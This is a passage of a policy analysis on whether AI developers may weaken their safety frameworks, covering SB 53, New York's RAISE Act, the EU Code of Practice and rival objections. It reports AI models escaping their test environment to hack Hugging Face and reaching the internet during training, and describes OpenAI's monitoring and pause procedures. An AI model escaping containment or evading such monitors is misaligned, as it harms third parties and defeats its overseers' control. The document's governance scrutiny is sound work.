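But the Seoul text has no clause on withdrawal, no penalty and no body to hear a complaint. The effect showed at its first deadline, the February 2025 summit, by which the companies had promised to publish frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which METR published late that year, covers twelve developers, including only ten of the sixteen original signatories.

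A company can at least state in its pledge how long the pledge will last. Companies that signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) said they intended to keep them in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. A company that withdrew earlier would contradict its own terms, and by the Commission's principles for states, those terms would count against it. However, the word "intend" weakens the commitment to that duration, since an intention can change.

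Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026 (full text in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Of the twelve developers with frameworks, only Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. They promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

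The Paris text is weaker than Seoul's on revisions. It refers to the Seoul commitments as groundwork but does not repeat the promise to give reasons for changes, and it has no clause on withdrawal or enforcement. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

One passage, which could become stronger with time, commits the signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. A developer cannot rewrite such a standard as it can its own framework. But the developer has nothing to comply with until an authority adopts a standard, and the legal force will then come from national law.

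The pledges might bind the governments more than the companies. Heads of state and government can bind their countries by public declaration, as France's president did in 1974. But in Paris the governments mostly promised to cooperate, recognise or explore, and a court that reads such declarations narrowly would find little to enforce.

### Who can demand a reason

Gallagher concludes that there is "no barrier to weakening commitments when they become inconvenient". A related claim is that nobody outside a developer can demand reasons for a revision. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, offers a way to test this, using a definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. An organisation is accountable if outsiders can observe its conduct, a competent body can require it to justify that conduct, and that body can impose consequences. Of the six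 governance arrangements Rost compares, the voluntary commitments of AI developers have the weakest institutional design.

The claim is now too strong, though it was close to true when developers published the first frameworks. The FTC can investigate a developer that may have deceived its customers, investors can sue a publicly listed developer, and two attorneys general can question OpenAI about the terms it agreed with them. A customer whose contract gives it the right can also demand an explanation. Some laws now require developers to publish their reasons for changing their frameworks.

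Apart from those laws, there is still no general right to be told why a developer weakened a safety commitment. Each route depends on the weakening having affected something else, such as a purchase, a share price or a nonprofit's mission. If OpenAI removed its commitment on outside research access today, as it did in April 2025, the attorneys general could ask whether its directors had considered only the mission. A biosecurity researcher who lost access could write to the attorneys general but could not require them to raise the question.

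## Laws that require a reason when a safety framework changes

The argument's fifth premise requires an authority that can examine a developer's reasons for weakening a commitment and act on them. When Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, a California law on revising safety frameworks had been in force for nearly eight weeks, and the European Union had a code of practice that also covered revisions. A New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three require developers to explain changes to their frameworks, but they differ in what happens when the explanation is poor.

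### California's 30-day rule

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) reserves its main duties for large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of them to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the way it updates the framework, but the developer decides what to promise on each.

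SB 53 makes the weaker version of the fourth premise law for these companies by requiring a developer to follow the current text of its own framework. The stronger version, that a developer may not weaken the text without a good reason, depends on a separate provision, which requires a developer that makes a "material modification" to publish the new text and "a justification" for the change within 30 days.

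The act does not define which modifications are material, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. Zhu's test for a material change applies to each commitment, but the act refers to the framework as a whole, so a developer could argue that softening one sentence in a long document is not material. The act also does not require anyone to approve a change in advance. A developer could apparently weaken its framework on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the new text with its reasons on 31 March, unless a court decided that the old text applied until the new one was public.

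Only California's attorney general can sue. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million for each one. Gallagher argues that this does little to deter companies as large as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose annual revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion when she wrote, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

### A true reason and a sufficient one

Suppose a developer deletes its promise to let outside experts test every model before release. It publishes the new framework on time with a one-sentence justification: "We removed this commitment to give our teams more flexibility."

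The developer has probably complied with SB 53. The attorney general could argue that a justification has to do more than an explanation, and that a sentence that would fit any change does not justify this one. But the statute lists no criteria for a justification, and according to its opening findings the legislature intended "to create more transparency", so the text gives a judge little basis for rejecting the sentence.

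The same sentence would fail under the Committee's 2007 factors. It mentions no alternatives, consultation or independent review, and the developer would lose on each point because it would bear the burden of proof. Under SB 53, by contrast, the attorney general has to prove that the developer broke the law.

California's legislature could have shifted that burden, as it did for whistleblowers elsewhere in the same act. If a safety employee shows that reporting a danger probably contributed to the company's decision to punish them, the company must prove that it would have done the same anyway. It must prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a standard well above more likely than not. The provision on revisions contains no similar requirement.

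SB 53 does require the reason to be true. It bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If the developer in the example really dropped outside testing because the tests were delaying a launch, its sentence about flexibility might be misleading. Internal messages could prove this, and the act protects safety staff who take such evidence to the attorney general.

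A franker developer could write "outside testing was slowing down our releases" and have no further obligation. Its customers and investors would learn something useful, and legislators might act. But no official could reject the reason as inadequate or order the developer to resume the testing. The Committee cannot order a state to restore a benefit either, but it can find that the state's reasons were inadequate.

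### New York's version

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the act closer to California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

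The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's 30-day rule almost word for word. The attorney general enforces the act, which gives no one else a right to sue, so a biosecurity researcher who lost access to OpenAI's models would be no better off in New York than in California.

Two differences between the state laws could matter for backward steps. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas a Californian one need only describe how the developer "approaches" it. More detail would give critics a firmer baseline against which to judge later changes.

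The other difference is that New York will have a regulator. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act, and the big developers will pay its costs. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's powers to make rules and enforce the act as broad. The department might use them to define a material modification or specify what a justification must contain. Such rules could supply much of what California's law lacks without new legislation, though developers might challenge a rule that went beyond explaining the statute and restricted what they could change.

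### Europe's minimum standard

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow it must show by other means that it complies with the act and may face closer scrutiny, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General Purpose AI Models* (2025).

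The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, has stricter rules on revisions than SB 53. With every update, material or not, a signatory must include a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated". The changelog must have a version number and a date. A signatory that replaced a file under the same version number, as Meta did in March 2025, would break this rule.

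The signatory must also give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, unredacted access to the update within five business days of the company's final approval. The AI Office therefore sees the change after the company has decided on it, though possibly sooner than the public would in California.

The changelog rule alone would not stop a signatory from giving a weak reason for changing its framework. "To give our teams more flexibility" would satisfy the rule, just as it would satisfy California's. The Code's main protection is its requirement that the framework remain "at least state-of-the-art" after the change. The signatory must also define measurable risk tiers, explain how using them keeps the risks acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable. Google DeepMind's reworded threshold, with its comparison to "historical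 rates", might be too vague to count as measurable.

These requirements set a minimum level of protection but do not prevent reductions that stay above it. Suppose the state of the art is for two outside teams to test each model. A signatory that had promised five teams could cut the number to three and still exceed the minimum. The AI Office would receive a changelog but would have little ground to object. Under the presumption against backward steps, the developer would have to justify the cut.

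The European standard therefore works more like the Covenant's minimum core, except that it should rise as methods improve. A developer that never changed its framework could fall below the standard without violating non-retrogression. The standard might also drop if developers all weakened their practices together. The Code's glossary links the state of the art to the forefront of research, so a practice should not stop qualifying just because companies stop following it. But the AI Office would find it harder to insist on a practice that no developer still followed.

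The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can request information, obtain access to models and require recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains that the rules become enforceable for older models only in 2027.

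The Commission also needs staff who can tell a good reason from a bad one. When it published the Code in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter warned that the AI Office needed many more staff. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the act to grow to 200. They also saw no one there whose job was to follow developments in frontier AI.

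| | The Committee's presumption | California and New York | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The level of protection already reached | The version that the developer is replacing | The state of the art |
| Burden | On the state, once a critic has shown a deliberate backward step | On the attorney general, to prove a violation | On the provider to justify its risk criteria, and on the Commission to justify a penalty |
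| Standard for the reasons | The six factors of 2007 | The developer must publish them, and they must not be materially false or misleading | None for the change itself, but the new framework must be good enough |
| Who can reject them | The Committee | Nobody, if they are merely weak | The AI Office can find the new framework inadequate |
| Remedy | Recommendations | A penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Fines, restrictions and recalls |

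Europe's examiner is strong but does much of its work out of public view. Signatories have to publish only a summary of their framework and its updates, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. In California, developers must publish the whole framework, minus redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security, but no official can act on a poor reason for changing it.

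### The document the law covers

A legal duty to justify changes to a framework does little if the important promises are in a different document. OpenAI names its Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. It also uses the Governance Framework as the public summary of its European framework. In the Governance Framework's section on revisions, OpenAI promises to record changes and justifications for "material updates" in a changelog and publish them within 30 days. It also promises to present those updates to the Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board.

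OpenAI has made no such arrangement for the Preparedness Framework, which it expects to cover practices beyond the legal minimum. If it dropped one of those practices, it could argue that SB 53 did not require a justification. Anthropic could make the same argument about its Responsible Scaling Policy, because it wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California. On that view, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to explain version 3.0 of the policy, the best-explained revision in Zhu's collection.

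The attorney general could answer that SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. Both the Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy fit that description, whatever their developers call them. A developer could reply that the act requires it to publish "a" framework covering the ten subjects, and that it has done so. The text supports either reading. The ban on misleading statements is broader and covers anything a developer tells the public, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk.

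Gallagher notes that Anthropic's compliance document attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. She expects an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the document, because Anthropic wrote it to be easy to comply with. SB 53 gives every developer a reason to write this way, since it penalises a company for breaking a promise but not for declining to make one.

xAI's revision of June 2026 looks like a better test of the 30-day rule. xAI removed its limit on lying without publishing any explanation that Zhu could find. If xAI met the revenue threshold and relied on that document to comply with SB 53, it should have published a justification by July. It may have done so somewhere that Zhu did not find. If it did not, the attorney general would not have to argue about the quality of xAI's reasons, because there would be none.

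### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's release of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 raised the other question under SB 53, whether a developer has followed its existing framework. The law had been in force for less than two months, and OpenAI had not yet published its Governance Framework.

The Midas Project alleged that the model lacked the safeguards against misalignment that the Preparedness Framework required, although OpenAI had said in its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards".

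OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement covered only models that could also act on their own for long periods, an ability it said it could not robustly evaluate. That admission considerably weakens its defence, because a developer may never have to apply a safeguard that is required only once a model shows an ability the developer cannot reliably test for.

If The Midas Project's reading is correct, and the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework under SB 53 at the time, the release broke the law. Gallagher reports no action by California's attorney general or any other authority. An investigation could have begun unannounced, so the lack of news does not mean that officials accepted OpenAI's reply.

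The attorney general would have to persuade a court that The Midas Project's interpretation of the text was correct. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. A similar rule would suit safety frameworks well, because the developer writes the text and benefits from any ambiguity. SB 53 does not include such a rule, though a judge might apply the one from contract law.

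The dispute also shows how the two halves of SB 53 work together. OpenAI could have ended the argument about future models by adding the condition on autonomy to its framework. It would then have had to give the public a justification, and "to clarify ambiguous wording" would probably have been enough. By Zhu's test, that edit would weaken the duty to apply safeguards by making it arise less often. Under the Committee's approach, OpenAI would have to show why models with dangerous hacking skills needed fewer safeguards when nobody could measure their autonomy.

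### Revisions before and after SB 53

Zhu compared revisions from before and after 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. On the strict reading, which counts a vague mention as silence, developers left 60% of material changes unannounced before that date and 67% after it.

| | Before SB 53 took effect | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions with an account from the developer | 3 | 5 |
| Material changes | 153 | 239 |
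| Unannounced on the strict reading | 92 (60%) | 160 (67%) |
| Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them | 78% | 72% |

The data cannot show that the law made developers less open, and Zhu does not claim that it did. If the changes were independent, a gap of this size would arise by chance about 17% of the time. The real uncertainty is greater, because one company writes a single changelog covering dozens of changes. The two developers with a revision in each period also moved in opposite directions, with Anthropic's rate rising from 56% to 67% and Google DeepMind's falling from 75% to 48%.

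The figures are also a poor test of SB 53 because Zhu traced the Responsible Scaling Policy, not the compliance document that Anthropic wrote for California. The largest revision in the second group may therefore fall outside the 30-day rule. The rule also does not require developers to identify each change, so a developer could comply fully by explaining the general aim of a revision, without changing Zhu's rate. The comparison is some evidence that the law had no obvious effect on developers' habits in its first months, but weaker evidence that it failed to do what it was designed to do.

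### Listing every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment, as well as give a reason. The list would state whether each change strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers could check against the text. Some of the revisions Zhu studied show what this would add. The entries on the right are illustrations.

| Developer's own account | What an entry in the list might say |
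|---|---|
| Microsoft: "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" | Minimum frequency of discussions about updating the framework cut from every six months to every twelve. Weaker. |
| OpenAI: no mention | Commitment to continue outside research and government access removed. Third-party evaluation now at OpenAI's discretion. Weaker. |
| Google DeepMind: definitions "sharpened" | "2x" example, 2020–2024 baseline and the word "can" removed from the threshold for AI research. Weaker. |

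An official or journalist could read such a list in a few minutes and know which reasons to ask for. It would also help auditors. Zhu points out that an auditor who checks a company against its current framework accepts every unannounced weakening as part of the standard. For European signatories, the AI Office could start comparing versions itself without waiting for a new rule, because it already receives each one.

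Developers could meet the duty in form only. Zhu worries mainly about a redline that marks every edit, from a moved comma to a deleted safeguard, without showing which ones matter. Zhu also suggests that a redline would satisfy the duty "mechanically", but this seems too generous, because the proposed duty includes stating the direction of each change, which a redline does not do. A regulator could avoid the problem by requiring both a redline and a list.

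The label saying whether a change strengthens or weakens a commitment is another weak point. DeepMind could sincerely list its new threshold as stricter, and a developer that both strengthened and weakened the same commitment could report only the strengthening. A false label might count as a misleading statement under SB 53, but an arguable one would not. Developers would also still decide which changes were material, unless a regulator defined "material" at the level of individual commitments, as Zhu does.

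A list of changes is also of little use if nobody can find the earlier text. Anthropic's compliance framework has an itemised changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the first three from the site where it hosts the framework. Readers can therefore see what Anthropic says it changed but cannot verify it. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its framework and any modified version but does not expressly require it to keep old versions online, a rule that would be easy to add.

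Even a perfect list of changes would support only the argument's first premise, by making backward steps easy to identify. A developer could label 56 changes "weaker", give one poor reason for all of them, and still comply. To create a non-retrogression rule, a legislature would also have to set criteria for the reasons and give someone the power to reject them.

### Proposals to change the laws

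Developers' proposals in 2026 mostly concern other gaps. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes OpenAI as the first major lab to call for changes to the law. In July, two models that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the breach, because the act's reporting duties cover only events such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone.

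OpenAI wants the law to cover models that are still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would close a gap, but the request as reported would not change the 30-day rule, so OpenAI would not have to explain revisions to its own framework any more than it does now.

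Federal law could remove the rule, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. President Trump had already issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation when New York enacted its law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. Gallagher notes that the White House did not propose a federal safety-framework requirement to replace those laws.

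In June, OpenAI instead proposed what it called "reverse federalism". Congress would write recent and pending state laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and a bill in Illinois, into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. If Congress copied the 30-day rule unchanged, developers across the country would have to give a reason for material changes, but the reason would still not have to be sufficient.

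In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would pre-empt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. California's requirement to publish a justification looks like a disclosure rule, so the bill could have abolished it unless the final text included a replacement.

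Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. The department could ask a federal court to block a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe. Critics objected that this was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Shakeel Hashim of the publication Transformer noted that Anthropic's bill set no standards or licensing for evaluators and made a dangerous model much harder to block. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

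Anthropic responded that its wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Even under the original bill, the court would consider the danger from a model, not the developer's reasons for changing its policy. A developer could remove a safeguard from its framework years before any risk became imminent, and the government would have no grounds to go to court.

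## Whether a rule against weakening would do more harm than good

A legislature could close the main gap in these laws by letting an official reject a developer's reasons for weakening a safety commitment. The four serious objections are that companies might promise less, mistakes might become harder to correct, developers' frameworks might keep commitments that nobody follows, and careless rivals might overtake careful companies.

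### Promising less to begin with

A company that can never take a promise back has a reason not to make it. Suppose a promise of outside testing earns a developer $10 million a year in customers' trust and costs it $4 million. There is a one-in-five chance that conditions change and the cost jumps to $40 million. The promise is then worth making under some rules and not others:

| Rule on withdrawing the promise | Expected value of making it |
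|---|---|
| The developer may withdraw freely | 0.8 × 6 = $4.8 million |
| The developer may never withdraw | 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 30 = −$1.2 million |
| The developer may withdraw after a justification that costs it $5 million | 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 5 = $3.8 million |

Only the absolute ban deters this promise, and the Committee's presumption is not an absolute ban. But if the trust were worth $5 million instead of $10 million, the developer would lose $0.2 million by promising under a duty to justify, while it would still gain $0.8 million if it could withdraw freely. A duty to justify therefore deprives the public of some promises that developers barely wanted to make. The example also assumes that the examiner accepts the justification, and the duty comes closer to a ban the more often examiners refuse.

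A developer could also keep making promises but word them so loosely that nobody could show it had weakened them. This is a real danger, although developers have not made precise promises when free to weaken them either. The median framework scored 18% in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, when no law restricted revisions. A legislature can reduce the problem by requiring certain content, as the European code does, and by letting developers put an end date on a promise. If a developer promises to use two outside testing teams until the end of 2028, using fewer in 2029 does not weaken that promise.

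### Correcting mistakes

The first frameworks were guesses about models that did not exist yet, and some of the guesses were bad. OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, and this rewrite is the best available test of whether a rule against weakening would obstruct a necessary correction.

A year earlier, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out one of the faults: version 2 did not specify how OpenAI would respond to Critical capabilities. It instead required OpenAI to halt further development of any model with such capabilities until the company had specified suitable safeguards, which was a sensible stopgap while no model came near the threshold.

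On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced stricter security requirements for the model and a pause in any Astra work that did not yet meet them. Other Astra work could continue. Whether this honoured the instruction to halt depends on whether security controls announced within a day count as a specified Critical standard.

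The breach of Hugging Face's systems exposed a different fault, in OpenAI's monitoring. The company had concentrated on the uses it thought riskiest and had not monitored every training run in which a model used tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not monitored the model that escaped because it underestimated what the model could do.

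By 18 August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations involving tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol model. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (fragment of text) it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. It expects staff to pause the work if a critical security boundary seems to have failed and they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

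Two later documents extended these changes. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". In November, the company divided a model's life into research, internal use and external release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) summarises the scheme.

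OpenAI had still not, it seems, published a version 3 by late November. Its safety report on the GPT-6.2 models, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes at length, rated them against the same High and Critical thresholds. The rewrite therefore consists so far of announcements about practice, and almost all of them are stricter than what came before. Two points could turn out to be weaker once OpenAI writes them into the framework:

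- **The halt.** A new framework will presumably replace the instruction to stop developing a Critical model with a list of safeguards that allow development to continue. That would be more useful than a stopgap, but it would also remove a duty to stop.
- **The internal check.** Version 2 gives an internal Safety Advisory Group the task of recommending safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞, the November document provides only that the group may check decisions at each stage, under the oversight of a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

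On this evidence, the objection about mistakes is weaker than it looks. OpenAI found its old rules too lax, and a rule against weakening lets a developer tighten its rules immediately. The objection applies only to commitments that turn out to be too strict or badly designed. xAI's limit on lying, for example, was badly designed, and xAI could easily have justified replacing it with a better number. A developer in that position loses some time, and how much that matters depends on how fast the examiner works.

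### Promises that nobody follows

The easiest way for a developer to satisfy a rule about the text of its commitments is to leave the text unchanged. It could dissolve the team that carries out a commitment and still comply by keeping the sentence, while a competitor that honestly deleted the sentence would have to defend itself. Outsiders may be unable to tell the two cases apart, as in the dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team.

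Practice can also lag behind a new promise. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitors detected within 15 minutes that a model in training had reached the internet, and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. That is hard to reconcile with the 30 minutes the company had announced in August, unless staff had reason to think the alarm was false. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and it now has a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Comparing versions of the framework would not have revealed any of these events.

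The objection shows that the rule should cover practice as well as text, as the Committee's doctrine does. Otherwise it would reward a company that stopped following a commitment but left it in the text. The rule could, for example, require an annual statement, checked by an outsider, of which commitments the company carried out. A developer that wanted to delete a commitment it no longer followed would then have to admit when it had stopped following it.

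### When one developer holds back

The remaining objection is that a rule binding one developer helps the developers it doesn't bind. Anthropic used a version of this argument to defend its 2026 revision. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models the problem mathematically. The model uses no data from real companies, but it makes the argument precise enough to check.

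Two developers race through an average of *W* development steps towards a prize *B*. At each step a developer is either safe or unsafe. A safe developer pays a small cost *c* and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a faster speed *s*. The two also share a small income *b* at every step in proportion to their speeds. Whoever finishes first takes the prize, and they split it if they finish together. If a developer has been unsafe throughout, there is a probability *p* that a disaster wipes out all its gains.

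With the values that Han and colleagues use most (*B* = 10,000, *W* = 100, *s* = 1.5) and a disaster risk of 50%, the average payoffs per step are roughly these, leaving out the small terms *b* and *c*:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 75 | 37.5 |

Two safe developers get 50 each, while two unsafe ones get 37.5 each. But each developer does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, so both end up with 37.5. For example, an unsafe developer racing a safe one wins a prize worth 150 per step at its higher speed and keeps it half the time, which averages 75 per step.

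The outcome depends on the risk. In the model, developers copy whichever strategy earns more, so a population of them drifts towards one behaviour:

- If *p* is below 1 − 1/*s* (33% here), unsafe development spreads, and the developers as a group do better that way.
- If *p* is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*) (33% to 78%), unsafe development spreads although everyone would do better being safe.
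- If *p* is higher still, safe development spreads without any help.

Han and colleagues then let the developers commit to safety before they start. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. If a developer agrees and then acts unsafely, either its partner or an outside institution slows it down, and a partner that does this may slow down too. A developer that refuses to commit is not penalized. Punishing every unsafe developer, by contrast, discourages risk-taking even where the risk is low enough that taking it benefits the group. Allowing commitments avoids this, and it also produces more safety in the middle range when punishing slows the punisher down by a fairly large amount. The results for the middle range are worse if the penalty is small.

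The commitment succeeds because it is conditional. At intermediate risks, the most successful strategy is to commit, act safely with a partner who also commits, punish a partner who cheats, and act unsafely towards anyone who refuses to commit. A developer that is always safe gets the 0 in the table when its rival is unsafe, which supports the objection to binding one company alone. These results also support a rule against quiet weakening, because a developer that can rewrite its pledge after the other has committed faces no real penalty for cheating.

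The model's largest flaw for this purpose is that a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. An AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who are not in the race. Once their losses are counted, the range of conditions in which unsafe development benefits "everyone" shrinks and may disappear, so over-regulation is less of a concern here than the paper suggests. Cheating in the model is also visible at each step, while real developers know little about each other's training runs. And because the model's developers never revise a commitment, it offers no evidence about how hard revision should be.

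### Rules with another party and an enforcer

States have the same fear of being undercut, and some have dealt with it by making non-retrogression mutual. The Trade and Cooperation Agreement that the European Union and the United Kingdom signed in December 2020 bars each side from weakening its labour or environmental protection below its level at the end of that year in a way that affects trade or investment between them. Either side can take a complaint to a panel of experts. If the panel finds a breach and the offender does not correct it, the other side may suspend some of its own obligations under the agreement.

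A separate clause allows countermeasures if the two sides' standards diverge enough to materially harm trade, even if neither side has taken a backward step. This protects a party that improves its standards while the other leaves its own unchanged, which non-retrogression does not cover.

The trade condition can make such clauses hard to use. In 2017, a panel under a trade agreement between the United States, Central American countries and the Dominican Republic rejected a US complaint that Guatemala did not enforce its labour laws. The panel found failures at several workplaces, but the United States had not proved that they affected trade in the way the agreement required. A rule for AI developers that required proof of harm would probably fail in the same way, because the harm may be years away.

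In *Repubblika* (2021, case C-896/19), the EU's Court of Justice found a rule against backward steps in the EU treaties. A Maltese association had challenged the prime minister's role in appointing judges. The Court held that a country that joined the Union by accepting its values may not later change its laws in ways that reduce protection for the rule of law, including the independence of judges. Malta had joined in 2004, and it won because its 2016 reform had strengthened that independence. The reform created a committee to vet candidates and required the prime minister to give parliament reasons for ignoring the committee's advice.

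The Court left some doubt about whether a country that improves after joining may later fall back to its original level. But the rule has force. The Court applied it to Poland's disciplinary system for judges in July 2021. That October, in a related case, it ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for ignoring an interim order.

Environmental treaties mostly state the principle but cannot enforce it. The Escazú Agreement, a 2018 treaty on environmental rights in Latin America and the Caribbean, lists non-regression among its principles, but its compliance committee cannot punish anyone. Under the Paris Agreement, each new national climate target is supposed to go beyond the last. In 2020, Brazil kept its target of cutting emissions to 43% below their 2005 level by 2030, but raised its estimate of the 2005 level from about 2.1 to 2.8 billion tonnes, so the same percentage allowed about 1.6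 billion tonnes in 2030 instead of 1.2 billion. No treaty body could reverse the change, and Brazil itself restored the old limit in 2023, under a new government. DeepMind's switch to "historical rates" carries a similar risk.

| | Baseline | Who can complain | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU–UK agreement | Protection in force at the end of 2020 | The other side | Suspended trade obligations |
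| *Repubblika* | At least the level when the country joined | The Commission, another member state, or a litigant through a national court | A binding judgment, and fines if the state ignores it |
| Paris Agreement | The country's previous target | Nobody with power to compel a change | Discussion and criticism |
| Developer's own framework | Whatever version the developer last published | Nobody, unless a law or contract applies | Whatever the developer chooses |

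If one party to the EU–UK agreement weakens its standards, the other loses, so it has a motive to watch and the means to retaliate. A company policy has no such second party. The rule in *Repubblika* is backed by a court and a text that Malta cannot amend alone. Of the three, the Paris Agreement is most like a safety framework, because it has no enforcer and countries can recalculate their own baselines.

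### A floor agreed by developers

Developers could create a second party by agreeing on a minimum set of safeguards that all of them would keep. This would answer the objection about rivals, at least among those who joined, but it would not bind a company that stayed out. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, handled that problem by restricting trade in those chemicals with countries outside it, but private companies have no comparable power.

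OpenAI has moved towards a joint approach. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* backs collective action among developers, combined with government measures to monitor them and shift their incentives. On 30 November 2026, the company proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, which developers could pass only by showing that they had adequate safeguards. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to competitors, but it leaves open the exact threshold and how to pass the check, so nobody could yet tell whether a member had broken the agreement.

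Competition law is a further obstacle. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work need not wait for one.

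US law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Executives who separately say they favour going slower have not necessarily agreed with each other, so the subscribers need evidence of a deal. A signed floor would provide it, and a court would then ask whether the deal was unreasonable. Good intentions may not be enough to defend it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous.

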